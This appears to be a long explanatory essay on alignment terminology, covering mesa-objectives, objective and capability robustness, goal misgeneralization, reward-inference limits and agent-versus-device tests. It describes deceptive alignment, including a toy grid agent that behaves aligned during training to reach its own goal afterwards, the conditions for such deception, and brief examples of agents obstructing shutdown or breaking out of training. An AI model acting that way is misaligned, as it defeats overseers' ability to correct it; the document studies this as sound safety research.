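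The toy example of deception takes place on a 3 × 3 grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The agent goes through five episodes, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in either of those, training replaces its mesa-objective with the base objective, and it goes to A from then on. An agent that goes to B during training therefore reaches B only once, while an agent that knows all this can go to A twice and then reach B three times.

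Like Hubinger's agent whose mesa-objective is to reach the green arrow, this one behaves in training just as an aligned agent would. This doesn't refute the first implication, since the agent is not inner aligned. But it makes the implication hard to use, because one would have to examine an agent's mesa-objective directly to infer its objective robustness from inner alignment.

### From the base objective to people

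The second implication assumes that alignment is transitive, so that if the behavioural objective is aligned with the base objective, and the base objective is aligned with people, then the behavioural objective is aligned with people. This holds if the agreement is exact. If the optimal policy for the behavioural objective is also optimal for the base objective, and every policy optimal for the base objective is acceptable to people, then that policy is acceptable to people.

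However, the argument has a gap if impact alignment with the base objective permits a loss up to some tolerance C. Outer alignment only concerns models that perform optimally on the base objective, so it doesn't cover a policy that performs slightly worse than optimally.

Suppose a caretaker robot earns 1 for each of 100 nightly tasks, one of which is closing a gas valve. Every optimal policy completes all 100 tasks. Suppose also that people would be happy with any robot that did so, which makes the base objective outer aligned. But the robot has learned an objective that includes only the 99 tasks other than closing the valve. If it pursues that objective perfectly, it earns at least 99, which is acceptable if C is 1, even though it may leave the gas on every night.

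Setting C to 0 would close the gap, but few trained agents could meet that standard. The alternative is to require that every policy within C of the optimum be acceptable to people. In the example, closing the valve would then have to be worth more than 1. This is a much stronger requirement on the base objective than outer alignment, because the designers have to ensure that perfect performance is good and also weigh every serious failure correctly.

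An agent can also be intent aligned without being objective robust. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* describes human values as inner alignment failures relative to the brain's reward circuitry, because people care about things other than what that circuitry rewards. Yet human values are the only known examples of human-compatible values. On this view, insisting on solving both inner and outer alignment rules out the only kind of process known to produce such values. This is compatible with Hubinger's diagram, which gives sufficient conditions, but it is an objection to treating the diagram as a list of requirements.

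### From a good objective to good results

The third implication has a similar gap, because capability robustness requires an agent to do "well" on its behavioural objective, while intent alignment concerns only the optimal policy. An agent that does very well by its own standard can still do badly by another.

In the earlier example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a door, a red ball and doing nothing, with base rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and behavioural rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0. The optimal policy under both is always to go to the door, so the agent is objective robust even with a tolerance of 0. Now suppose the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. It barely prefers the door to the ball, so it goes to the door about 52.5% of the time and to the ball about 47.5%. It earns 0.995 per step on its behavioural objective, or 99.5% of the maximum, which most people would call doing well, but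 only 0.525 on the base objective.

So objective robustness and capability robustness together guarantee robustness, as the second diagram assumes, only if "well" means almost perfectly. If going to the ball also injures someone, the same numbers give a counterexample to the third implication. The optimal policy harms nobody, but the agent causes an injury on nearly half of its steps while coming within 0.5% of the best possible score.

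Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, raised another problem in a review that accompanies *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. She imagined an AI researcher who means well but is unwittingly building an unaligned AI that could transform the world. The researcher seems intent aligned, since her behaviour shows a good objective, but the result may be a catastrophe. If the third implication is true, the researcher must lack capability robustness, but Kosoy could not see in what sense the researcher lacks it.

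The researcher wants people to survive, so if we judge her by the outcome, building such a system is a very poor way to pursue her own objective. By that standard, an agent is capability robust only if it never makes a disastrous mistake, even about things it had no way of knowing. If "well" instead means as well as anyone could do with the same information, she may be capability robust, and the implication fails. The implication holds only if capability robustness is defined so strictly that it already rules out every serious accident.

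Kosoy also doubted that any agent could do well in new situations unless those situations were limited in some way. No-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. She guessed that Hubinger had in mind an agent that either keeps learning or notices that a situation is unfamiliar and fails gracefully. More generally, she wanted mathematical notation and precise definitions in at least one very simple model. The valve and ball examples suggest that she was right to ask, because the gaps are hard to see until one quantifies "well" and "aligned".

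### Sorting failures

Hubinger points out that an agent can be objective robust without being inner aligned. For example, a network that follows the fixed rule "step towards the nearest door" does not search, so it has no mesa-objective and cannot be inner aligned, but its behavioural objective can still agree with the base objective. Designers may therefore be able to achieve objective robustness without finding or correcting a mesa-objective. Demski counts this as an advantage of focusing on objective robustness, though he warns that dealing with inner alignment directly may be the only way to achieve objective robustness.

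Hubinger's definitions also settle where particular failures belong.

| Case | Type of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to maximize paperclips | Outer alignment | The base objective is harmful even when a model pursues it perfectly |
| A red-seeker that follows a fixed rule | Objective robustness | Its behavioural objective differs from the base objective, but it has no mesa-objective |
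| A red-seeker that searches for routes to red things | Inner alignment, and so also objective robustness | Its mesa-objective differs from the base objective |
| A deceptive agent that searches | Inner alignment, and so also objective robustness | It has the wrong mesa-objective and conceals it |
| A door-seeker that gets stuck in unfamiliar corridors | Capability robustness | It has the right objective but pursues it badly |

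An agent can be robust without being safe. If the base objective is to make as many paperclips as possible, a perfectly robust agent makes them reliably in every situation, sacrificing everything else. Its objective robustness and capability robustness both make it more dangerous; if it lost its skill outside the factory, for example, it would do less damage.

Hubinger classifies deceptive alignment as an objective robustness problem by ruling out the alternatives. A deceptive agent is trying to do the wrong thing, so the problem is its intent rather than its capability. He also denies that deception is ever an outer alignment problem. In the grid example, the base objective rewards reaching A, but the agent goes to B three times. It therefore does not perform optimally on the base objective, and its misbehaviour is no evidence against that objective. If deception requires a learned optimizer,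 it is more specifically an inner alignment problem.

Hubinger and colleagues set three conditions for deceptive alignment. The learned optimizer must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights. It must also know that training selects it by some base objective and have some idea of what that objective is. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end. An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to wait, so it would go straight to B and training would correct it.

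As with the red-seeker, Hubinger's conclusion about the deceptive agent holds only if the agent's behavioural objective depends at least partly on what it does, or would do, after training.

### Defining intent by the mesa-objective

Demski thought that this dependence on behaviour made "intent alignment" a poor name. The behavioural objective is defined by what a system actually does, so intent alignment in Hubinger's sense is largely a fact about the system's impact. Demski asked why one would then distinguish intent alignment from impact alignment at all. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* he proposed two changes:

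- Intent alignment should depend on the mesa-objective instead of the behavioural objective, so that flawless pursuit of the mesa-objective would have to be acceptable to people.
- A new term, inner robustness, should describe an agent that does well on its mesa-objective even outside the training distribution.

In this diagram, inner robustness replaces capability robustness. Inner and outer alignment now lead directly to intent alignment, and intent alignment and inner robustness lead to impact alignment. Objective robustness disappears, which Demski regretted because he considered it an important goal. He thought it fitted better in an approach focused on generalization, where outer alignment only has to hold on the training distribution and robustness has to cover everything else.

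His version has the clear advantage of pairing inner with outer alignment, which he expected beginners to find less confusing. It also drops the assumption that behaviour matches the mesa-objective, so the agent with poor eyesight can be described as intent aligned but not inner robust. The deceptive agent lacks intent alignment from the start, even if it never gets the chance to go to B. However, the problem of Kosoy's researcher remains. She wants the right things, but whether she is inner robust depends on the same unclear word "well".

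Demski also observed that Hubinger's scheme reflects the assumption that the worst catastrophes come from misaligned objectives. An approach based on generalization relies less on this assumption. Kosoy's researcher could cause a catastrophe without having a bad objective, which is a reason to take Demski's point seriously.

The main cost of Demski's version is that it applies only to agents that have a mesa-objective. A participant in the discussion agreed that intent should refer to something inside the model, but did not expect mesa-optimizers to appear in practice. This participant wanted a concept that also covered messier goals, such as several competing representations, heuristics and proxies that jointly determine behaviour. If only systems with a mesa-objective can act intentionally, the reply continued, then humans cannot. (Hubinger, when asked about humans under his own post, said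 that he would probably count them as mesa-optimizers, but not as central examples.)

Demski answered that a behavioural objective makes the same kind of simplification. Both notions summarize a policy by a function it optimizes, and they differ only in whether the system thinks in those terms. He did not believe in a fixed, central utility function either. In his view, an agent assigns expected values to many events and keeps adjusting them to make them more coherent. The more the agent holds a value fixed and changes the others to fit it, the closer that value is to a final goal. So there may be no sharp line between what an agent wants for its own sake and what it wants as a means.

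Rohin Shah, a researcher who prefers the approach based on generalization, was also pessimistic about finding mesa-objectives, in the usual sense of the term, in real systems. He was content to ask whether a system is trying to do what people want, without reducing this to a simple utility function. This requirement can be limited to inputs that are reasonably likely to occur, whereas he took a mesa-objective to apply to every input. Demski objected that judging why a model acts as it does would require about the same tools for reading its internals as finding a mesa-objective, plus an account of which reasoning is acceptable.

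The Sokoban networks give each side some support. They plan internally, which is evidence against the expectation that networks would not learn to search. But their path activations are closer to the messy goals described in the reply than to a single objective that could be read from the network and compared with the reward.

### How the names changed

Objective robustness is a property of an agent. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the term from Hubinger but wrote mostly about objective robustness failures, which are events. They define a failure as occurring when an agent trained on a reward function R earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different objective R′. A red-seeker that has never left the training levels lacks objective robustness but has not yet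 had an objective robustness failure.

When Koch and colleagues revised their paper in 2022, they replaced "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization", which Shah had proposed. They wanted to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. The old term referred to an agent acquiring the wrong goal, which can happen even when the reward function is flawless. But "the objective" in machine learning usually means the function that training optimizes, so a reader could easily take an objective robustness failure to be a flaw in the reward function.

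Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, illustrate this with a hypothetical assistant that schedules Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, she likes to meet friends in restaurants, so every booking the assistant makes receives correct feedback. If it has learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what Alice prefers, it will keep booking them during the pandemic and may try to talk her out of a video call.

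The two 2022 definitions differ slightly. Shah and colleagues also require the model to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, and they extend the concept beyond reinforcement learning to any learning system. Whether one can separate a wrong goal from a lack of capability in this way is a further question.

Shah and colleagues treat deception much as Hubinger does. They compare a model that does its task as intended with one that has an undesired goal but knows that its overseers may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two behave identically in training, so correct feedback does not determine which one training will produce. Shah and colleagues therefore count the deceptive model as a case of goal misgeneralization, whether or not it performs search.

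The papers differ on how goal misgeneralization relates to mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues call mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization. The revised paper by Koch and colleagues treats them as distinct, because a learned optimizer may have the right objective and an agent that does not search may have the wrong one. The second view fits the 2019 definitions better, since they allow for robustly aligned learned optimizers. Koch and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

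The broad use of "inner alignment" persisted even though Hubinger had tried to end it. Shah and colleagues distinguish between the objective designers intend, the one they use to build the system and the one that best describes its behaviour. They call a gap between the first two outer misalignment, or specification gaming, and a gap between the last two inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization. In this usage, a fixed rule that steps towards red is inner misaligned, although under the 2019 and 2020 definitions it has no mesa-objective that could be misaligned. A report of inner misalignment may therefore mean that a network searches for the wrong thing, or only that it behaves as if it had the wrong goal.

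Abdel Sadek and colleagues used "goal misgeneralization" in the title of their 2025 paper. The 2025 study of Sokoban networks by Taufeeque and colleagues and the 2026 textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* still use "mesa-optimizer" for systems that search internally.

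## Telling a wrong objective from a loss of competence

The red-seeker and the agent that stands still fail in different ways in the new corridor levels, but a single measure of robustness, such as the drop in score from familiar levels to new ones, does not distinguish these failures. Vladimir Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) therefore proposed separate measures of how well an agent's capabilities and its objective carry over to new situations. Hubinger makes the same distinction with the terms "capability robustness" and "objective robustness".

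### Why the difference matters

Mikulik considered a wrong objective the more dangerous failure in general, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them, for example to obstruct people who try to shut it down. To illustrate the danger, suppose the corridor's rewards change so that reaching a red object that is not a door subtracts 100 from the reward. No training level contains such an object, so training runs as before and can produce the same agents. If 2% of levels are new (q = 0.02), the door-seeker still averages 1. The agent that stands still averages 0.98, a loss of 0.02. The red-seeker averages 0.98 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, a loss of 2.02, which is 101 times as large.

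Shah and colleagues observed a similar gap in a simulated 3D world. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with help from a partner that knew it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this world, so the competent failure was much worse.

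Making an agent more robust is therefore not always an improvement. Mikulik suggested that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in new situations rather than stay competent at the wrong thing. A commenter on his note added that losses of competence may disappear as systems grow, while failures of alignment may get worse, so researchers need to know which kind they are looking at. Which failure is worse in a given case also depends on what happens when the agent stops, since freezing can do harm on a motorway but not in a corridor.

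Mikulik admitted that he had no obvious way to measure the two quantities. It turns out to be hard even to define them separately.

### How the distinction can collapse

To test for capability robustness, an observer has to infer an agent's behavioural objective and then measure how well the agent achieves it. Some objective always fits, since any behaviour can be explained by a reward for doing exactly what the agent does. The result of the test depends on how the observer infers the objective.

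If her method assumes optimal behaviour and uses everything the agent would ever do, it returns only objectives on which the agent does perfectly. For the agent that stands still, one of these is "1 for reaching a red door", under which standing still in the new levels is no mistake. The method would also find an objective at which a door-seeker that gets stuck in unfamiliar corridors is perfectly competent, even though that agent seems clearly to have lost skill. No agent can then lack capability robustness, so every failure counts as a failure of objective robustness. The inference also comes too late to be useful, because anyone who knows what an agent would do in every situation can judge its safety without knowing its objective.

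We can use a method that allows for mistakes to judge an agent incompetent, but only after deciding what counts as a mistake. The agent in the middle of the corridor may have the objective of reaching the door but lack the competence to do so, or it may have an objective that favours keeping still in unfamiliar places and be pursuing it competently.

When we infer an objective from a limited record, such as the training levels, several objectives fit, which is the problem Harris noticed. In the new levels, the red-seeker has lost its competence if we judge it by doors, but not if we judge it by redness.

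Measuring competence by the base objective instead of the behavioural objective does not separate a loss of competence from a wrong objective if the method for inferring objectives assumes optimality. Such a method will assign a different objective to any agent that does badly on the base objective, so every loss of competence would also count as a failure of objective robustness.

The claim that no agent can do badly on its own objective depends on allowing a wide range of possible rewards. Suppose the observer allows only rewards that add a number *a* for being a door and a number *b* for being red. Standing still in the new levels is optimal only if neither *a* nor *b* is positive, and walking to the red door in the familiar levels is optimal only if *a* + *b* is not negative. Both conditions hold only when *a* and *b* are 0, so under every other allowed reward the agent makes a mistake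 somewhere. But if the observer adds "is a red door" as a third feature, a reward for that feature alone makes both behaviours optimal. Whether the agent counts as incompetent or as having an unusual objective therefore depends on which features the observer chooses.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot show what counts as a mistake. They were writing about AI systems that try to infer what humans want, but their argument that any reward fits any policy also applies to trained agents.

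They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if

p(R) = π.

The observer knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, so watching the agent would teach her nothing more. By the theorem, for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. So even someone who knew everything about the red-seeker's behaviour could not rule out that it wants doors, or that it wants to avoid red things and is very bad at it. This ambiguity can remain however many environments the experimenter tries, unlike those Amin and Singh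 described, which either make no difference to behaviour or disappear when she varies the environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann identify three compatible pairs that exist for any policy but that hardly anyone would accept as a description of an agent. The table applies them to the agent that stands still in new levels and adds two pairs that are more natural.

| Planner | Reward function | Is the objective right? | Is the agent competent in new levels? |
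|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It has none | It cannot fail |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent in fact takes, 0 for others | No | Perfectly |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the agent in fact takes, 0 for others | No | Not at all |
| Finds the best reward it can reach, but freezes when a level is unfamiliar | 1 for reaching a door | Yes | No |
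| Finds the best reward it can reach, but freezes when a level is unfamiliar | 1 for reaching something red | No | No |

All five pairs produce the same behaviour in every level. By its own standard, the agent loses nothing in the first two rows but loses 1 at every step in the third. Its behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether it has the wrong objective, has lost its competence, or both.

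This ignorance is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose R gives 1 for the blue door and −1 for the red object, and a helper can't tell whether the agent's reward function is R or −R. If the helper goes to the door, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible return) is 0 under R but 2 under −R. If it stays put, its regret is 1 either way. For any policy, the regrets under R and −R add up to the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. Armstrong and Mindermann, who take the general result from earlier work on corrupted rewards, conclude that a helper with no knowledge of the planner can never rule out a regret of half the largest possible.

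### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

Many theorems of this kind matter less once one prefers simple hypotheses. Here, however, choosing the simplest compatible pair may not exclude the fixed routine or the reward for each actual action, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that both are simpler than they look. They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

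Take any compatible pair, including the one that correctly describes the agent. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns it into the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a fixed routine with a reward of 0. So for every compatible pair,

K(fixed routine, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the extra instructions. The same reasoning covers the other two degenerate pairs. All three are therefore within a small constant of the simplest pair, whatever that is. The constant depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that gives the correct pair the shortest code of all. The argument needs only a language in which operations such as "take the best action" are short to write.

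Choosing the simplest description also doesn't distinguish a planner and reward function from their opposites. If one reverses the sign of the reward function and has the planner reverse it back before planning, the policy stays the same and the description barely grows. A competent agent that seeks doors is therefore about as complex as an agent that hates doors and always chooses the worst action by its own standard. Knowing that training selected the agent for high scores doesn't help, because both descriptions fit the behaviour that earned those scores.

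Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human preferences has to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the reasonable pair seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

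A critic of the paper objected that its argument doesn't show that the reasonable pair is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. The reasonable pair might be that program, and the degenerate pairs slightly longer versions of it. The critic also thought the argument proved too much. One could describe the universe by an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens, yet simplicity still seems to help physicists find the real laws. Armstrong replied that an observer needs only two bits of information to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that slightly less degenerate ones would take their place. By the time the observer had excluded those too, she would have specified the right pair by hand.

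The critic's objection is stronger for trained networks than for humans, since a small network might really contain a compact search and a compact goal. But even then, an observer can't tell from simplicity alone whether the agent wants to reach its goal or avoid it. The observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think that people share such assumptions, which would explain why people often agree about each other's mistakes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, because running the fixed routine takes no longer than running the policy.

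### Evidence beyond the policy

The five pairs in the table make identical predictions about the agent as it is, but different predictions about an agent with the same reward function and a better planner. If the agent no longer froze, it would go to the blue door if it wants doors and to the red object if it wants redness. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction between attributing preferences to people to predict their behaviour and doing so to satisfy those preferences. The theorem doesn't prevent prediction, since any compatible pair is enough for that.

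An experimenter who can change the agent can therefore get evidence that isn't in its policy. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* replied to the theorem that researchers can often guess what kind of failure they face by fine-tuning a model (training it briefly on new data) or prompting it differently. Shah and colleagues use the same idea to define capability. By their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch.

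If a new network needs 10,000 episodes to learn to reach blue doors and the red-seeker needs only 100, the red-seeker already had the capability and was using it for something else. If the agent that stands still needs 9,000 episodes, it has lost most of its skill. If it also needs only 100, the skill survived and something prevented its use, but the test does not distinguish confusion from a preference for standing still. Shah and colleagues wouldn't call standing still goal misgeneralization in either case, because they look for a non-trivial task that the model performs almost optimally.

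Their condition also changes the classification of some red-seeking agents. If the blue doors have handles that the agent never learned to turn, it cannot reach the intended goal in the new levels. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, even if the agent walks straight to the red object. They describe their definition of capability as provisional. "Quickly" is a matter of degree, and tuning may give a network a new goal as well as reveal its existing abilities.

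The distinction is clearest when someone wrote the objective into the system. The same commenter gave the example of robots that plan by searching for a good path, which often do badly in new surroundings because the search is too weak to find one. One could program a robot in the corridor with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and a search that looks two moves ahead. It does well in a corridor of five cells, but in one of nine cells both ends are four moves from the middle, so no plan it considers earns more than standing still. IRL that assumed optimality would infer that the robot places no value on distant doors. But its program contains the reward for doors, and if someone extends the search to four moves, the robot walks to one.

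People still disagree about cases without a written objective. One reader offered a classifier that mislabels a panda as an example of a pure capability failure. Another asked why this was not a failure of objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. A third thought that the classifier had learned to use features that lowered its training loss but were unreliable elsewhere, and that this was neither kind of failure.

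For trained agents, the equivalent of reading the robot's program is examining the network. Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show what this can achieve. Alice has a very strong hand, which only an unlikely pair of tens could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win money and believe, from the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, from his manner, that he has the tens. The two objectives are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when they are high or low.

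This works only if the parts of the procedure represent what their labels suggest. Someone who saw the same program with meaningless variable names would have to work out which variable was the estimate of winning and which part expressed a preference. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" may leave a diagram of a network's components otherwise unchanged. One can also require, for instance, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, but such requirements are still assumptions about the network, not discovered in it. Interventions like those on the Sokoban networks provide some of the missing evidence, because they show how each component affects the agent's plans.

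### Putting a number on competence

Another commenter on *2-D Robustness* proposed a measure of competence that relies less on human judgement:

1. Use IRL to infer a reward function from the agent's behaviour in new situations.
2. Train a new system until it does as well on this reward function as the original agent.
3. Count the training steps it needed.

In the corridor the measure can give sensible results. A new system needs some training to walk to red objects as reliably as the red-seeker, but almost none to stand still. But the result depends on which reward function IRL returns. If it returns 0 for everything, an untrained system already matches the red-seeker. If it returns a reward for each action the agent takes, complicated behaviour can be scored as skill. A broken network that makes an arbitrary but fixed move in each of a thousand levels would score as highly competent, because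 a new system would have to learn all thousand moves to match it.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, avoid inferring an objective at all. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ from run to run. One approach associates bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective and variance with incoherence. Its main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error.

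The researchers tested language models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance, even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate an optimizer step by step, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently, and expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

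The corridor shows why this inference is doubtful. A run scores 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 if it does not, so the correct result is always 1.

| Agent and level | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-seeker, blue door and red object | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that stands still, blue door and red object | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wanderer, door at one end | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Red-seeker, red door and red object, choosing between them at random | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

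The measure shows how consistent errors are relative to the task, but not whether the behaviour serves another objective. The agent that freezes gets the same result as the red-seeker because both fail the same way every time. In a level with two red things, the red-seeker achieves its own objective perfectly on every run but gets the same result as an agent that wanders at random.

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the first of these objections to the imitation experiment. It argues that the smaller networks had a high bias because they could not follow the optimizer, not because they were inclined to do something else. The post adds that a model with a tiny error, almost all of it variance, would count as highly incoherent, so a high incoherence score is no reassurance about a model's goals. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency"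 would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. This dispute does not affect the finding about longer reasoning, as long as one reads it as a finding about consistency.

### Judging generalization directly

If objectives are so hard to separate from competence, one can try to divide the alignment problem without them. The generalization-focused approach divides it into getting the desired behaviour on the training distribution and then ensuring that the model behaves acceptably everywhere else. This approach is associated with Rohin Shah. In the comments on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, he recalled arguing in a 2018 talk that "daemons", an older name for misaligned learned optimizers, "are just distributional shift". He listed Mikulik's note among his influences.

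The generalization-focused approach uses a weaker definition of outer alignment, under which a base objective is outer aligned if it produces the desired behaviour on the training distribution. Hubinger's definition covers every input a model receives. A reward of 1 for reaching something red is not outer aligned by Hubinger's definition, because a model that is optimal under it will go to red objects that are not doors. The same reward meets the weaker definition because it rewards exactly what the designers want in the training levels, so the model's later mistakes count purely as a problem of generalization.

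This division is practical because designers can check behaviour on the training distribution, but not how a base objective would score every possible situation. They also don't need to decide what the reward "really" was in levels that training never included, since the answer doesn't affect the agent that training produces. The division applies equally to a network that searches, a fixed rule and a large bundle of heuristics. If each red object causes a loss of 100, designers can call the red-seeker's behaviour in the new levels unacceptable and the other agent's merely useless, without inferring an objective for either.

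Classifying failures by whether they happen during training can still give awkward results. One reader asked how to classify a model that breaks into the computer running its training and starts doing damage over the internet. This looks like an outer alignment failure under the weaker definition, because the misbehaviour happens during training, even if the base objective never rewarded it.

A larger question is what "acceptable" means. Shah's version, "trying to do what we want", avoids a precise mesa-objective but still distinguishes an agent that tries and fails from one that tries to do something else. Other definitions also rely on this distinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that some authors treat misalignment as a property of goals and others as a property of behaviour. It cites Joe Carlsmith as one of the second group. He counts unintended behaviour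 as misaligned only if it arises from problems with the system's objectives, so applying his definition requires deciding whether an objective or a lack of skill caused the behaviour.

Attributing an objective to an agent also helps testers find dangerous situations before the agent encounters them. Nobody can test every input, but a tester who suspects that an agent seeks red things knows to try a level with a red object in a harmful place. Supporters of this approach therefore keep the distinction but treat it as a spectrum, from models that simply break to models that competently pursue something unwanted. They worry most about the competent end, because a capable model can bring about much worse outcomes than one that has stopped working.

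A guarantee of acceptable behaviour would need further assumptions about both the model and the world. Shah pointed out that a neural network that learns to recognize handwritten digits, and generalizes well to new ones, can also memorize the same images with random labels. It then has no chance of labelling new images correctly. Explaining why the network generalizes therefore requires an assumption about where its data come from. Demski suggested infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that assumes only that partial models can capture some of the world's regularities. Shah found this assumption reasonable but thought in 2021 that the work had not yet made much progress towards claims about objective robustness.

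## Ascribing an objective only where it predicts behaviour

In 2021, Koch and colleagues narrowed the concept of a behavioural objective so that a system has one only if describing it as pursuing an objective helps to predict what it does. They took this condition from Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They left the concept informal because people already reason about intentions this way and a formal definition was outside the scope of their paper.

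Requiring an objective to predict behaviour rules out ascribing a trivial objective to a bottle cap, because doing so gives an observer no new predictions. It also rules out ascribing objectives to agents that move at random, because no proposed reward would predict their next move better than guessing. Some systems therefore have no objective, so not every failure has to be interpreted as the competent pursuit of one.

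### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already turned Dennett's idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*, which compares two ways of describing a system. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent description is a goal plus the assumption that the system pursues it more or less well. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe as an agent, even when it plays without any search, because its goal is to win, whereas its rule is a huge list of weights.

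The revised version of the 2021 paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), builds its formal definition on this comparison. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system saw and did. The observer starts with a prior η_agt, which gives each candidate reward function R a weight, and a prior η_dev, which does the same for each device d. She then calculates how probable τ is under each kind of description:

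p_agt(τ) = Σ over R of p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ over d of p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first sum is the agent mixture and the second is the device mixture. If she considers the two kinds equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

For a device, p_dev(τ | d) is just the probability that rule d produces τ in the environment. For an agent, she needs a model of how well it pursues R. Langosco and colleagues mention the maximum-entropy model, in which

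p_agt(τ | R) ∝ exp(R(τ)),

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. Under this model, the scale of the reward affects the result. Suppose the red-seeker can only walk straight to one end of the corridor or the other. With a reward of 1 for redness, the model gives it a 73% chance of going to the red object. With a reward of 10, the chance is 99.995%. The observer has to choose the scale, or include several scales among her candidates.

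By Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average over its trajectories there. The observer can then ask which objective the agent is pursuing by calculating the posterior, the weight that each candidate deserves after she has seen τ:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

Definition 2.1 does not specify how low the reward must be, or whether to average the probabilities or their logarithms. It also omits a condition from the paper's informal definition, that the agent appears to optimize a reward R′ different from the intended reward R. For example, an agent with the right objective, reaching the door, could take so many wrong turns in a new maze that it runs out of time. Its path may still be much easier to explain by a goal than by a rule, and its reward is 0, so it meets Definition 2.1.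 To exclude this case, the observer must also check that the posterior favours something other than the intended reward.

### Two tests in gridworlds

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system that moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent mixture had only four candidate goals, one for each balloon. An agent took a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averaged over all values of ε. A device chose its move based on its previous move and the type of cell in front of it. With 24 such contexts and four moves, there were more than 10¹⁴ possible deterministic rules.

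The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | As a device | As an agent | More probable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
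| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

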